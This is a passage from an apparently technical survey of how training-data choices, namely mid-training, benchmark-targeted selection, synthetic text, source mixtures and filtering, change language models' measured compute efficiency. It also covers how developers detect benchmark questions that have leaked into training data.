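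The newest mixtures also contain material for models that use tools. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a late training stage that includes long records of a model working through tasks step by step. Similar records make up 9% of the tokens in the *MidTool* (2026) mixture.

Two early OLMo models suggest how much changes to the training data can matter. Both had about 7 billion parameters and took about 10²³ FLOP to train. For the April 2024 version, the developers mainly improved the data mixture and the order in which the model saw the data, with only small changes to the architecture. The MMLU score rose from 28.3 to 54.3. The first score is barely above the 25 expected from guessing, so part of the gain may be the model learning to answer multiple-choice questions at all.

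### How mid-training works

Developers usually save their most specialised text for a late stage that they call mid-training. It comes after general pretraining and before the training that turns a model into an assistant. For OLMo 2 7B, the version with 7 billion parameters, the procedure was:

1. Train on the broad mixture for 3.9 trillion tokens, while the learning rate climbs to its peak and then slowly falls.
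2. Switch to a 50-billion-token sample of a smaller collection, called Dolmino Mix 1124, and lower the learning rate in a straight line to zero.
3. Repeat the second step twice from the same starting point, with the text in a different order each time.
4. Average the parameters of the three resulting models.

The three runs used 150 billion tokens, less than 4% of the model's total. In the larger OLMo 2 models, the late stage took about 10%. Nvidia switched to a higher-quality mixture after 94% of pretraining in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), but after about 75% in Nemotron 3 Ultra. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, mid-training used 100 billion of about 310 billion tokens. The ordinary networks in that study received the same mid-training, so it can't explain a difference between the two designs.

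Mid-training raised OLMo 2 7B's average on ten benchmarks from 53.0 to 62.9. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 24.1 to 67.5, while its MMLU score rose from 59.8 to 63.7. The 13-billion-parameter version, trained with more than twice the compute, had averaged 58.9 before its own mid-training. Mid-training raised the average less in larger models, by 9.4 points at 13 billion parameters and 7.0 at 32 billion.

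Some of this gain has nothing to do with the new text. A model generally improves when its learning rate falls to zero, whatever it is reading at the time. Walsh and colleagues measured this by running the late stage on the ordinary pretraining mixture as well as on several candidate mixtures:

| Text in the last 50 billion tokens | Multiple-choice tests | Open-answer tests | MMLU | 200 GSM8K questions |
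|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (end of pretraining) | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Ordinary pretraining mixture | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Better-filtered web, code and reference text | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Filtered web, mathematics and instruction data | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

On the multiple-choice tests, 4.4 of the 6.1 points came without any change to the training text. They came from the learning-rate schedule and the extra tokens, but an outsider comparing the first and last rows would have credited them to data. The ordinary mixture didn't raise the GSM8K score, so the 18-point gain there came from the new text. With only 200 questions, though, a gap of two or three points means little.

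The specialised text can be a tiny part of the total. In one short run, Walsh and colleagues trained the model on 576 million tokens, about 200 million of them mathematics and the rest web text. This added about 0.015% to the tokens of the main stage. The model's score on the 200 questions rose from 28.5 to 63.5, and its MMLU score barely changed.

The form of the text mattered too. A collection of synthetic word problems with answers in Python code lowered the score to 25.0. After another model rewrote the solutions as English explanations and conversations, the score was 65.5. The run with rewritten text was about twice as long, but the extra length is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap.

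Olmo 3 is a newer case, and its two sizes allow a rough conversion of score gains into compute. Before mid-training, the 32-billion-parameter model had used about 4.3 times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter model. This ratio and the difference between the two models' scores at that point give the slope b in the formula 10^(θ/b), where θ is the smaller model's score gain from mid-training.

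| Test group | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | Gain of the 7B model as a compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.5 | 59.8 | 48.4 | 8.3× |
| Code | 19.8 | 31.9 | 29.8 | 5.8× |
| MMLU | 62.3 | 66.9 | 71.7 | 2.0× |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 71.3 | 76.1 | 1.7× |

On this estimate, a stage that added 1.7% to the compute improved results as much as increasing compute about 8× would have on mathematics and 2× on MMLU. The estimate is fragile because its slope comes from two models, and the gains again include the effect of lowering the learning rate. The mathematics figure also extrapolates beyond the larger model's score. But the spread between the rows is nearly as wide as the spread the Apple researchers found between tests.

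The choice of checkpoint also affects a comparison. After mid-training, Ettinger and colleagues trained the model to handle longer documents, and the 7B model's mathematics score fell from 59.8 to 54.4.

### How knowledge of the tests enters the data

The people who chose or wrote this late-stage text knew which tests they would run, and that knowledge reached the data in several ways.

Pretraining data can now include instruction data, which pairs requests with good answers. Developers once kept it for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a separate stage after pretraining. Nemotron 3 Nano's pretraining mixture has three categories of synthetic data in this style, for general, scientific and coding requests. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) also lists instruction data as a separate category. In OLMo 2, most of the instruction data came from Flan, which researchers built by putting existing benchmark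 datasets into question templates. Such data can raise scores before any fine-tuning. When Ettinger and colleagues removed instruction data and worked-out reasoning from a candidate mixture for Olmo 3 and kept the number of tokens the same, the mathematics score fell from 48.7 to 43.1.

Developers also have models rewrite web text as questions and answers. Trinity Large's training data includes web pages converted this way. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-4o mini turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions in seven formats. Compared with web text alone in a short trial, the new questions raised MMLU from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered GSM8K from 22.4 to 21.2. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) announces synthetic pretraining data aimed at two subjects, formal logic and economics, and at a test format, "multiple choice questions".

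It is less certain whether the question format itself helps. Ettinger and colleagues tried five synthetic subsets of an Nvidia web collection and found that only the one with varied question-answer pairs was worth using. The other four did worse than natural text. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) found almost no difference when it compared mid-training on real web pages from the same collection, on question-answer versions of those pages, and on both. The average scores were 44.0, 44.1 and 43.9. All three runs included the same mathematical text, which may have supplied most of the benefit. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that synthetic text worked better mixed with original web text than alone, so the share of synthetic text matters as well as its format.

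Many benchmarks come with a training set, which contains practice questions separate from the test. The late stage of OLMo 2's training included the GSM8K training set, along with 7,924 synthetic examples made by changing the numbers in those questions, and further rewrites. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. In a trial, training on the resulting text raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. Walsh and colleagues list GSM8K among OLMo 2's held-out benchmarks, meaning those they did not use for decisions during development, even though the model was trained on GSM8K's training questions. They acknowledge that GSM8K was only partly held out, since they used 200 of its 1,319 test questions to choose data.

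The least visible way to change the training data is to choose the mixture of sources through trial runs. For Olmo 3's main training stage, the developers trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens with different shares of the sources. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to benchmark questions, then fitted an equation for each benchmark that predicted the result from the shares. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average, subject to a limit on how often any source could repeat. The chosen mixture had much more text on science, mathematics and software. When they tested it with models of 1 billion parameters, those models did worse than models trained on the natural mixture on only 13 of 54 tasks. When the developers changed the target to mathematics, code or question answering, they got a different mixture that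 favoured that target.

These choices can raise some scores and lower others. Ettinger and colleagues ran the late stage of training twice, with the same architecture and 100 billion tokens each time. The run weighted towards mathematics, code and reasoning scored 60.8 on mathematics and 65.9 on general question answering. The run weighted towards general text and question answering scored 27.5 on mathematics and 72.5 on general question answering.

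The finished models show a similar pattern. Olmo 3 7B differs little in architecture from OLMo 2 7B, apart from a longer context and attention layers that mostly look back only 4,096 tokens. It trained on about 50% more tokens and scored 13 points higher on mathematics and 20 higher on code, but 10 lower on Jeopardy trivia questions. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the gains largely to the emphasis on scientific and technical text, which they also blame for the small losses in general knowledge. The score also rose from 49.6 to 63.5 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems that the group did not use to guide development. The data therefore improved the model's reasoning and coding, but a comparison on those subjects alone would miss the losses in general knowledge.

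### Counting the compute behind synthetic text

Synthetic text has a cost that the usual estimate of training compute leaves out. A teacher, the model that writes the text, takes compute to run and took far more to train. With both included, the compute multiplier becomes

multiplier = C_old / (C_new + G + s × T)

where C_old is the compute the old method needs to reach the score, C_new is the new model's own training compute, G is the cost of writing the text, T is the cost of training the teacher, and s is the share of T that one charges to the new model.

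OLMo 2 7B took about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The largest synthetic source in its training data was 6.5 billion tokens of mathematics generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an assistant model from Alibaba. A model with N parameters needs about 2 × N operations for each token it generates, so G, the compute used to generate this data, was about 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.05% of the training run. Walsh and colleagues estimate that training Qwen 2.5 7B itself took about 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than four times as much as training OLMo 2 7B.

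Suppose an older method would have needed 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP to match OLMo 2 7B's score. That figure is invented, but it shows how far the accounting can move the result:

| Compute charged to the new model | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Its own training | 3.0× |
| Its own training and writing the text | 3.0× |
| The above and 10% of the teacher's training | 2.1× |
| The above and all of the teacher's training | 0.54× |

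How to count the teacher's training compute depends on the question. A developer who can download an already trained teacher saves the full 3.0×, but one who has to train the teacher first saves nothing, as with the first DistilBERT. For a trend across the whole field, it makes sense to divide the teacher's training compute among all the models that use it, but nobody knows how many there are.

Even generating synthetic data can take substantial compute. A 7-billion-parameter teacher would need about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to write the 8 trillion synthetic tokens generated for the Trinity models, roughly 60% of OLMo 2 7B's entire training compute. Published accounts of training tend to omit this compute. Ettinger and colleagues' unusually detailed account of the 56 days it took to train Olmo 3 32B has no entry for the models that wrote its synthetic data.

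Some distillation uses no synthetic text. Google trained Gemma 2 9B to match a larger model's probabilities for each next token. Walsh and colleagues list Gemma 2 9B's training compute as 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which covers only the student. By those figures, it looks much more efficient than Llama 3.1 8B, since it averages 67.8 against Llama's 61.8 and used about 40% less compute. If the teacher had 27 billion parameters, running it over the 8 trillion training tokens would have taken another 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the saving would disappear even without counting the compute used to train the teacher.

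Some people count such gains as data because anyone can use the finished text to train any network, while others count them as algorithmic because they come from a procedure somebody invented, including the prompts, the checks on the answers and the choice of teacher. Suppose a new model is 6× more efficient, with factors of 2× from architecture, 1.5× from filtering and 2× from synthetic text. If filtering counts as data, the model's algorithmic gain is 4× when synthetic text counts as an algorithm and 2× when it counts as data.

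A practical way to isolate architecture is to check whether a gain can be transferred to another network as a text file. Rewritten web pages can be transferred this way, so they belong with data. Matching a teacher's probabilities changes what the network is trained to do, so it fits better with the model recipe. It is safest to report either gain on a separate line.

### Facts to collect before comparing two models

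Fully open developers publish most of the following. The right-hand column marks what closed developers usually withhold.

| Fact | Closed developers |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters, and how many are active on each token | Withheld |
| Training tokens at each stage, including repeats | Withheld |
| Sources and their shares at each stage | Withheld |
| Filters, and the examples of good text used to build them | Withheld |
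| Amount of instruction data, rewritten questions and benchmark training sets | Withheld |
| Benchmarks that guided the choice of data, and benchmarks kept aside | Usually withheld |
| Teachers, the amount of text they wrote and the compute they used | Withheld |
| Learning-rate schedule, and whether mid-training came before the reported score | Withheld |
| Method for removing test questions from the training data | Sometimes described in outline |
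| Tokenizer | Sometimes published |
| Prompts and scoring rules for each benchmark | Often published in part |

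## Measuring how much efficiency data selection adds when the architecture is fixed

To measure how much compute a change in training data saves, researchers train one model recipe on several datasets and compare the resulting models. Repeating this at several compute budgets gives them a scaling curve for each dataset, from which they can calculate the compute multiplier of the better one. Every run uses the same architecture, so architectural differences can't contribute to the multiplier. In most of these studies, researchers evaluate the models on benchmarks because training loss isn't comparable between datasets.

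### The DCLM testbed

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DCLM, a large public testbed for such experiments. Its pool contains 240 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl. A participant picks one of five compute budgets, from 2 × 10¹⁹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, selects text from the pool, and trains a standard Transformer on it with fixed code and settings. DCLM then evaluates the model on 53 tests. The main measure is an average over 22 of them, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 100.

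Small runs predicted the results of large ones fairly well. Across ten ways of selecting data, the scores of models with 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.885 with those of 7-billion-parameter models, and the scores of models with 1.4 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.919. This let the group test many ideas with less compute, and they ran 416 experiments in all.

To build their best dataset, DCLM-Baseline, the group first removed spam and repeated text using the rules of an older collection, RefinedWeb. They then ran every document through a fastText classifier, a small, fast program that scores documents based on their words and pairs of neighbouring words, and kept the top 10%. They had trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random pages from RefinedWeb.

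The choice of good examples made a big difference, as these results for models of 7 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens show:

| Training text | 22-test average |
|---|---|
| C4 (an older filtered web crawl) | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| Top 10% by similarity to Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Top 10% by similarity to Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 37.5 |
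| Top 10% by similarity to OpenHermes and ELI5 | 41.0 |
| Top 20% by similarity to OpenHermes and ELI5 | 38.7 |

OpenHermes 2.5 is a collection of synthetic requests and answers for training assistants. ELI5 is the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", from which Li and colleagues took high-scoring posts. Earlier developers had mostly used Wikipedia and books as their examples of good text. Li and colleagues chose instruction data and Reddit explanations because the resulting models scored best, and they found human judgments of quality of limited use. The dataset is benchmark-directed, even though nobody wrote exam questions for it, because they used test results to decide what counted as good text.

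In another set of runs, doubling the training tokens raised the 22-test average by 3.2 points on one dataset and 4.8 on another. At those rates, the best filter's 6.8-point lead over C4 is equivalent to training with roughly 2.7× to 4.4× as much compute. A direct comparison with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, gave a similar result. A model trained on 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline averaged 44.1, while a model trained on twice as many tokens of FineWeb-Edu averaged 41.9.

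The group's best-known comparisons are with Meta's models. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 280 billion tokens, nearly matched Llama 2 7B on the 22 tests (48.9 against 49.2) and beat it by 5 points on MMLU, with a seventh of the compute. A longer run came within half a point of Llama 3 8B on the 22 tests with 6.6 times less compute. These figures are harder to attribute to data selection because Meta used its own model recipes. The longer run also added code and mathematics and ended with a specialised training stage. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, far more than is efficient for its size, so its results are easy to match with less compute.

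Leaked questions don't seem to explain the gains. When the group removed passages that matched MMLU questions and retrained, the MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7. However, *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on English-French models, argues that DCLM's classifier would raise the share of leaked questions in any pool that contains them. It bases this on a test in which four quality classifiers ranked 35 documents of benchmark questions hidden among 100,000.

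### Selecting text by its similarity to the tests

The Apple researchers, whose study came up earlier, made the target of data selection explicit in July 2025. Their method, BETR (benchmark-targeted ranking), has four steps:

1. Convert practice questions from the chosen benchmarks, together with their answers, into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Do the same for a sample of web documents.
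2. Rank the sampled documents by their similarity to each question, and score each document by its best match.
3. Train a fastText classifier to recognise the documents with the highest scores.
4. Run the classifier over the whole pool and keep the top 10% of tokens.

In step 2, scoring each document by its best match gave an average of 62.2 on ten common tests, compared with 58.2 when the researchers rewarded documents for being fairly similar to many questions. They used practice questions to keep the real tests out of the selection process, but this hardly affected the result. Selecting by the actual test questions gave 62.4, against 62.3 for the practice questions, so the gain evidently came from finding the right kind of text.

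To measure compute multipliers, they trained 53 models on each of 11 datasets, more than 500 in total. The models had 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and read 1.1 to 152 billion tokens. Since small models often score near chance, the researchers fitted the curves in two stages. The first applies the usual loss formula to L_i, the loss on the correct answers to benchmark i. The second converts that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

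accuracy_i = c₁/(1 + e^(−k(L_i − L₀))) + c₂

They fitted the constants separately for every benchmark and dataset, because models trained on text selected in different ways had different accuracy at the same loss. Together, the two equations predict a score for any amount of compute. The researchers then averaged the compute multiplier over the range of scores reached with both datasets.

The comparison used two pools of text. In the DCLM version of RefinedWeb, data selected for the ten tests was 1.8× more efficient than DCLM-Baseline. In Nemotron-CC, an Nvidia collection with 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens, it was 2.5× more efficient. The headline figure of 2.1× lies between the two. The gain over unfiltered text was 4.7× in both pools, but "unfiltered" only means that no quality classifier was used to choose the training set. Rule-based filters that discard most of the raw crawl had already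 been applied to the RefinedWeb pool.

These are multipliers for six of the ten tests over the unfiltered Nemotron-CC pool, for DCLM's filter and for BETR with two different targets:

| Test | DCLM filter | BETR aimed at 39 other tests | BETR aimed at these ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 3.2× | 6.1× | 10.4× |
| MMLU | 3.3× | 6.6× | 5.2× |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 1.3× | 4.4× | 3.6× |
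| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 0.9× | 0.4× | 9.5× |
| HellaSwag | 1.1× | 0.6× | 2.7× |
| WinoGrande | 1.9× | 1.5× | 1.8× |
| Average of all ten | 1.9× | 3.0× | 4.7× |

On PIQA, selecting data for one target cut the compute needed by a factor of 9.5 compared with unfiltered text, while selecting for the other required 2.5 times as much compute. That is a difference of about 24-fold with the same network and data pool. Ho and colleagues estimated a 7.2× gain from the switch to the Transformer, so on this test an undisclosed difference in data selection could easily hide a major change in architecture or be mistaken for one. On WinoGrande, none of the filters made much difference. The researchers suggest that selection works best when the relevant knowledge is found in particular documents, and less well when a test depends on skills that a model picks up from ordinary text.

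### Whether the gain carries over to other tests

The ten tests cover science, trivia, common sense and language, which looks like a reasonable sample of what a model can do. The Apple researchers used the 39 other benchmarks to check this. The models in this table had 7 billion parameters and read 1.4 trillion tokens from the RefinedWeb pool:

| Data selection | Ten core tests | 39 other tests |
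|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |

Training on data targeted at the ten core tests gave scores 1.7 points higher on those tests than training on DCLM-Baseline, but 2.1 points lower on the other 39. The 1.7-point gain is well outside the noise, since the standard deviation across ten repeats of a shorter run was 0.24. On the other 39 tests, the targeted data did no better than unfiltered text. A developer who published only the core results could truthfully claim a large efficiency gain, even though a user who cared about the other tests would get none.

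The reversal was milder in Nemotron-CC. Training on data aimed at the ten tests gave a score of 48.5 on the other 39, below the 50.4 from DCLM's filter but above the 45.0 from unfiltered text, so part of the gain carried over. The Apple researchers took the 39 tests from DCLM's own test suite, which Li and colleagues had used to choose their filter. This gave DCLM-Baseline some advantage on those tests, so unfiltered text is the more neutral comparison.

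Data aimed at the 39 tests also did well on the ten core tests, matching DCLM-Baseline in one pool and beating it in the other, 66.6 to 65.9. This is good evidence of broad improvement, but slightly weakened because some of the 39 resemble some of the ten. The 39 include Jeopardy questions, for example, and the data did particularly well on TriviaQA. It did worse than unfiltered text on PIQA and HellaSwag.

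Selecting text for a narrower target generally gave lower average scores. With 140 billion tokens, a model trained on text selected for HellaSwag alone scored well on HellaSwag but averaged 54.1 on the ten tests, below the 56.0 for unfiltered text. Going from one target benchmark to five didn't improve the average on tests outside the target, but going beyond five did. Selecting text that resembled Wikipedia gave 55.9, no better than unfiltered text. Selecting with DCLM's examples gave 60.2, and selecting with the 39 benchmarks gave 60.9.

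These filters don't choose mostly the same documents, as they would if they were all finding the same high-quality text. DCLM-Baseline and the selection aimed at the 39 shared only 32% of their documents, yet produced models with nearly equal scores. The two BETR selections shared 47% and produced models with different strengths.

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) examined what quality classifiers select by training 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections of web text. Scores on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter became stricter. But for most sets of good examples that the filter was supposed to imitate, the model's loss on the examples themselves fell and then rose, so the strictest filters made the model worse at predicting those examples than less strict filters did.

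The explanation is in how a classifier ranks documents. If it works perfectly, it ranks document x by the ratio

p_good(x) / p_web(x)

where p_good is the probability of finding the document among the good examples and p_web the probability of finding it in the ordinary crawl. A document can score highly because it is typical of the good examples or because it is very unlike ordinary web pages. A strict filter favours text that is both, which leaves out much of the variety in the good examples. The part it keeps happens to resemble common benchmarks.

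Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a stricter test of quality, under which dataset A is better than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B's text at least as well as a model trained on B itself. When they artificially degraded text by shuffling the words in some documents, the cleaner datasets mostly passed. Datasets filtered by quality classifiers did not show this pattern. The group concludes that such filtering is only "a way to better align with downstream evaluations".

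That may be too harsh, since few users need a model that predicts poor web pages well. But their test suggests a way to check whether a dataset improves a model broadly. The dataset should help on benchmarks that nobody used to choose it, and preferably on several kinds of held-out text.

### Tuning the share of each source

Filters choose documents within a source. Developers also have to decide how much of the training text should come from each source, and with 17 sources they can't try every combination at full scale. RegMix, a widely used method that *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) analyses in detail, estimates the best shares from many tiny models:

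1. Draw 512 random mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile. Each mixture is a list of 17 shares that add up to 1.
2. Train a model with 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of each mixture. These small models are proxies for the large one.
3. Record a target for each proxy, such as its held-out loss or a benchmark score.
4. Fit a regression that predicts the target from the 17 shares.
5. Search for the mixture with the best predicted result, and train the large model on it.

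A regression that added up a fixed benefit for each source would always predict that the best mixture is a single source. The fitted equation therefore has to capture interactions between sources, such as code helping when it is part of the training set but not when it is all of it.

Training the search's 512 proxies takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the usual formula, not counting the parameters that encode the vocabulary. That is 2% of the compute needed to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens.

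*RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) improved on the method for a model of the same size. RegMix uses only the final loss of each proxy, whereas RegMix-D fits the regression to losses recorded throughout training. This let the researchers predict the best mixture for each stage of training and change the shares as the run went on. The resulting model outperformed RegMix's across 13 tests, and still did so with only 128 proxies, a quarter of the original number. Since both methods trained the same target model on the same sources, the improvement came from the mixture and its timing.

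The third step determines whether the result is benchmark-directed data. If the target is a benchmark score, the regression systematically tunes the data to that benchmark, much like the search behind Olmo 3's mixture, whereas information about the tests is unlikely to enter the mixture if the target is loss on general text. Another common method, DoReMi, avoids benchmarks during the search. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) explains that DoReMi adjusts the shares while one proxy is training, using the proxy's own losses on each source, and the averaged shares are then used to train the large model. People can still choose between the methods by comparing benchmark scores afterwards.

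The best mixture for a small model may not be the best for a large one, although all of these methods assume it is. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that the best share of knowledge-heavy text grows with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code shrink. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that tiny proxy models become inaccurate when developers tune for mathematics and code together with general ability, because the proxies haven't trained enough to show differences between mixtures on hard problems. Many developers instead use mid-sized proxies, which are more accurate but need far more compute. A mixture can therefore give a larger gain in a small trial than in the final model, even if the architecture doesn't change.

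### How filtering gains change with compute

The same problem affects filters. The Apple researchers repeated their Nemotron-CC experiment while keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of the text. With less than 10²¹ FLOP, the 3% filter was best. At around 10²² FLOP, the 10% filter was best, and their curves project that 30% will be best beyond 10²³ FLOP. They summarise the trend as

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

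where F is the best percentage of tokens to keep and C is training compute. The formula gives 4% at 10²⁰ FLOP and 22% at 10²³ FLOP, which are closest to the tested rates of 3% and 30%. Their largest models for this fit used about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation.

The likely reason is that a small model can learn only so much, so it does best when its limited training goes to the most relevant text. A larger model can also learn from messier text and benefits from its variety. The trend went in the same direction in the RefinedWeb pool, but the exponent was 0.14 and the projected best rate at 10²³ FLOP was only 10%. The point at which filtering would stop helping is uncertain. Extending the two formulas until they reach 100% puts it at about 10³⁰ FLOP in the RefinedWeb pool and about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the other. The researchers warn that the formula may not hold at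 extreme scales.

If developers keep the same filter and train for longer, its advantage can shrink quickly. At 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens from the RefinedWeb pool, a model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 5.0 points higher on the ten core tests than one trained on unfiltered text. With ten times as many tokens, the lead was 1.5 points. The tenfold increase raised the unfiltered model's score by 7.3 points. At that rate, the first lead is equivalent to training on 4.8 times as many unfiltered tokens, and the second to 1.6 times as many. The 1.6× estimate is probably too low, because scores rise more slowly at larger budgets. The 4.8× estimate is inflated by MMLU, which contributed half of the 5.0 points. The unfiltered model scored 27.4 on MMLU, barely above guessing, so the filter's main effect there was to get the model clearly above chance sooner.

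### When the selected text runs out

Heavy filtering also reduces the supply of text. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC is 630 billion tokens, so a developer who wanted to train on 15 trillion would have to go through it about 24 times. The Apple researchers assumed an unlimited supply of text, so their multipliers don't account for any efficiency lost to repetition.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, measured that cost. They trained models of 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens each, drawn from smaller and smaller samples of DCLM-Baseline. They also varied weight decay, a training setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages the model from memorising its text. The table gives the average on DCLM's 22 tests:

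| Passes over the text | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Ten passes lowered the score by 6.1 points with the usual weight decay, but by only 2.7 points when weight decay was doubled. With the doubled setting, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline still beat a single pass over RefinedWeb, which is ten times larger. So repetition reduces the gain from filtering but doesn't eliminate it, at least up to ten passes.

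These experiments hold the model recipe fixed to compare datasets fairly, but a recipe can suit one dataset better than another. With the usual weight decay, an experimenter would have underestimated the repeated dataset by 3.4 points. A fair comparison holds the architecture fixed and tunes settings such as weight decay separately for each dataset, with equal effort.

Fang and colleagues expected filtering to lose its advantage once text became much scarcer than compute. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this with a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and five filtered versions of that sample. The strictest version, made with DCLM's filters, kept 2.1% of the tokens, or about 14 million. Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes on each version for as many passes as were useful, and measured loss on three held-out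 collections: web text, educational pages and synthetic text.

In the smallest models (15 million parameters), the unfiltered sample never looked likely to catch up with four of the five filtered versions. In models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample beat all five after enough training. Deliberately bad text did surprisingly little harm. When the researchers added documents with their words in random order, the larger models eventually learned something from them, perhaps because words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

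These experiments measure how good a model can get from a fixed supply of text with unlimited compute, whereas a compute multiplier measures how little compute a model needs to reach a given score. To connect the two, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb's filters on samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to DCLM's full pool of 240 trillion. They predict that unfiltered text could become the better choice from about 10³⁰ FLOP, more than a million times the training compute of Llama 3 8B, and the filters' multiplier would then fall below 1. They estimate that RefinedWeb's filters still save compute until that point.

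## Checking for leaked test questions

A filter that selects training text for its resemblance to a test may also select the test's questions. Developers can search their training text for those questions, but outside researchers usually can't see that text and have to look for signs of leakage in the models' answers.

### How test questions get into training data

Most benchmarks are public, so people repost their questions in code repositories, forum threads and papers, and web crawls collect the copies. Some benchmarks are built from material that was already online. The coding problems in SWE-bench, for example, come from open-source projects that had published their bug fixes before the benchmark existed.

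Other leaks are harder to recognise. A website may reword or translate a question. A teacher model that trained on a test can reproduce its questions in synthetic text, and the developers of a student model trained on that text may never find out. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), an Nvidia report, lists paraphrases, translations and other derived samples among the leaks that a search for matching text misses. It adds that, besides inflating scores, leaked questions can lead developers to pick a worse model, because they use the same benchmarks to choose between checkpoints.

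### Searching the training text

The simplest check looks for sequences of words that a training document shares with a test question. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pretraining dataset, searched about 62 million documents this way for questions from nine benchmarks. It flagged 243 documents and called the rate negligible. But 117 of them matched 322 questions from MMLU, and the number of leaked questions matters more than the number of documents.

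The Apple researchers used a similar search to check BETR, their method of selecting text that resembles benchmark questions. Removing the overlaps from the RefinedWeb pool lowered the average on their ten core tests from 62.5 to 62.3, which is within the normal variation between runs. Verbatim copies therefore explain almost none of the gain in that pool. However, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports no such check for Nemotron-CC, because that pool contains rephrased text that matching word sequences can't detect. BETR's larger multiplier over DCLM's filter, 2.5×, comes from this unchecked pool.

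To find reworded questions, *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) proposed a search in two steps:

1. Convert the test questions and training documents into vectors, and shortlist the documents closest to each question.
2. Ask a strong language model whether each shortlisted document is a reworded version of the question.

Nvidia used a similar procedure on the data for the later training stages of its Nemotron 3.5 models. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, it removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data. Those samples matched 1,808 (6.0%) of the benchmark questions, across 22 of the 30 benchmarks checked. This search can miss a leak if the first step fails to shortlist it or the model misclassifies it. Pretraining datasets are far larger, so searching them takes more compute.

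A score may still be inflated after a developer discards every leaked question, because training on those questions can raise scores on the rest of the benchmark. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 and Qwen models on test questions that had been reworded without changing their content. Scores also rose on other questions from the same benchmark, though not on related benchmarks. Text that was only similar to the test questions produced no such gain. At realistic rates of leakage, the reworded questions could raise scores on the unseen questions about as much as exact copies did.

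Many checks also fail to detect translated test questions. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained models on translated test sets. The models scored higher on the original tests, and existing detectors did not flag the contamination. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), researchers gave four open-weight models increasing amounts of benchmark data in Arabic, and all four improved on MMLU in English.

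Yao and colleagues also devised a check that doesn't require the training text. They replaced the wrong options in each multiple-choice question with correct answers to other questions. The new options rarely fit the question, so this version should be easier for a model that understands it, but a model that has memorised the answers may have trouble choosing because every option matches a memorised answer.

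### Comparing flagged and clean questions

After a search for leaked questions, a developer can compare the model's scores on the flagged questions with its scores on the rest. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) notes that Llama 3's developers did this and estimated possible gains from leaked questions of up to 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag.

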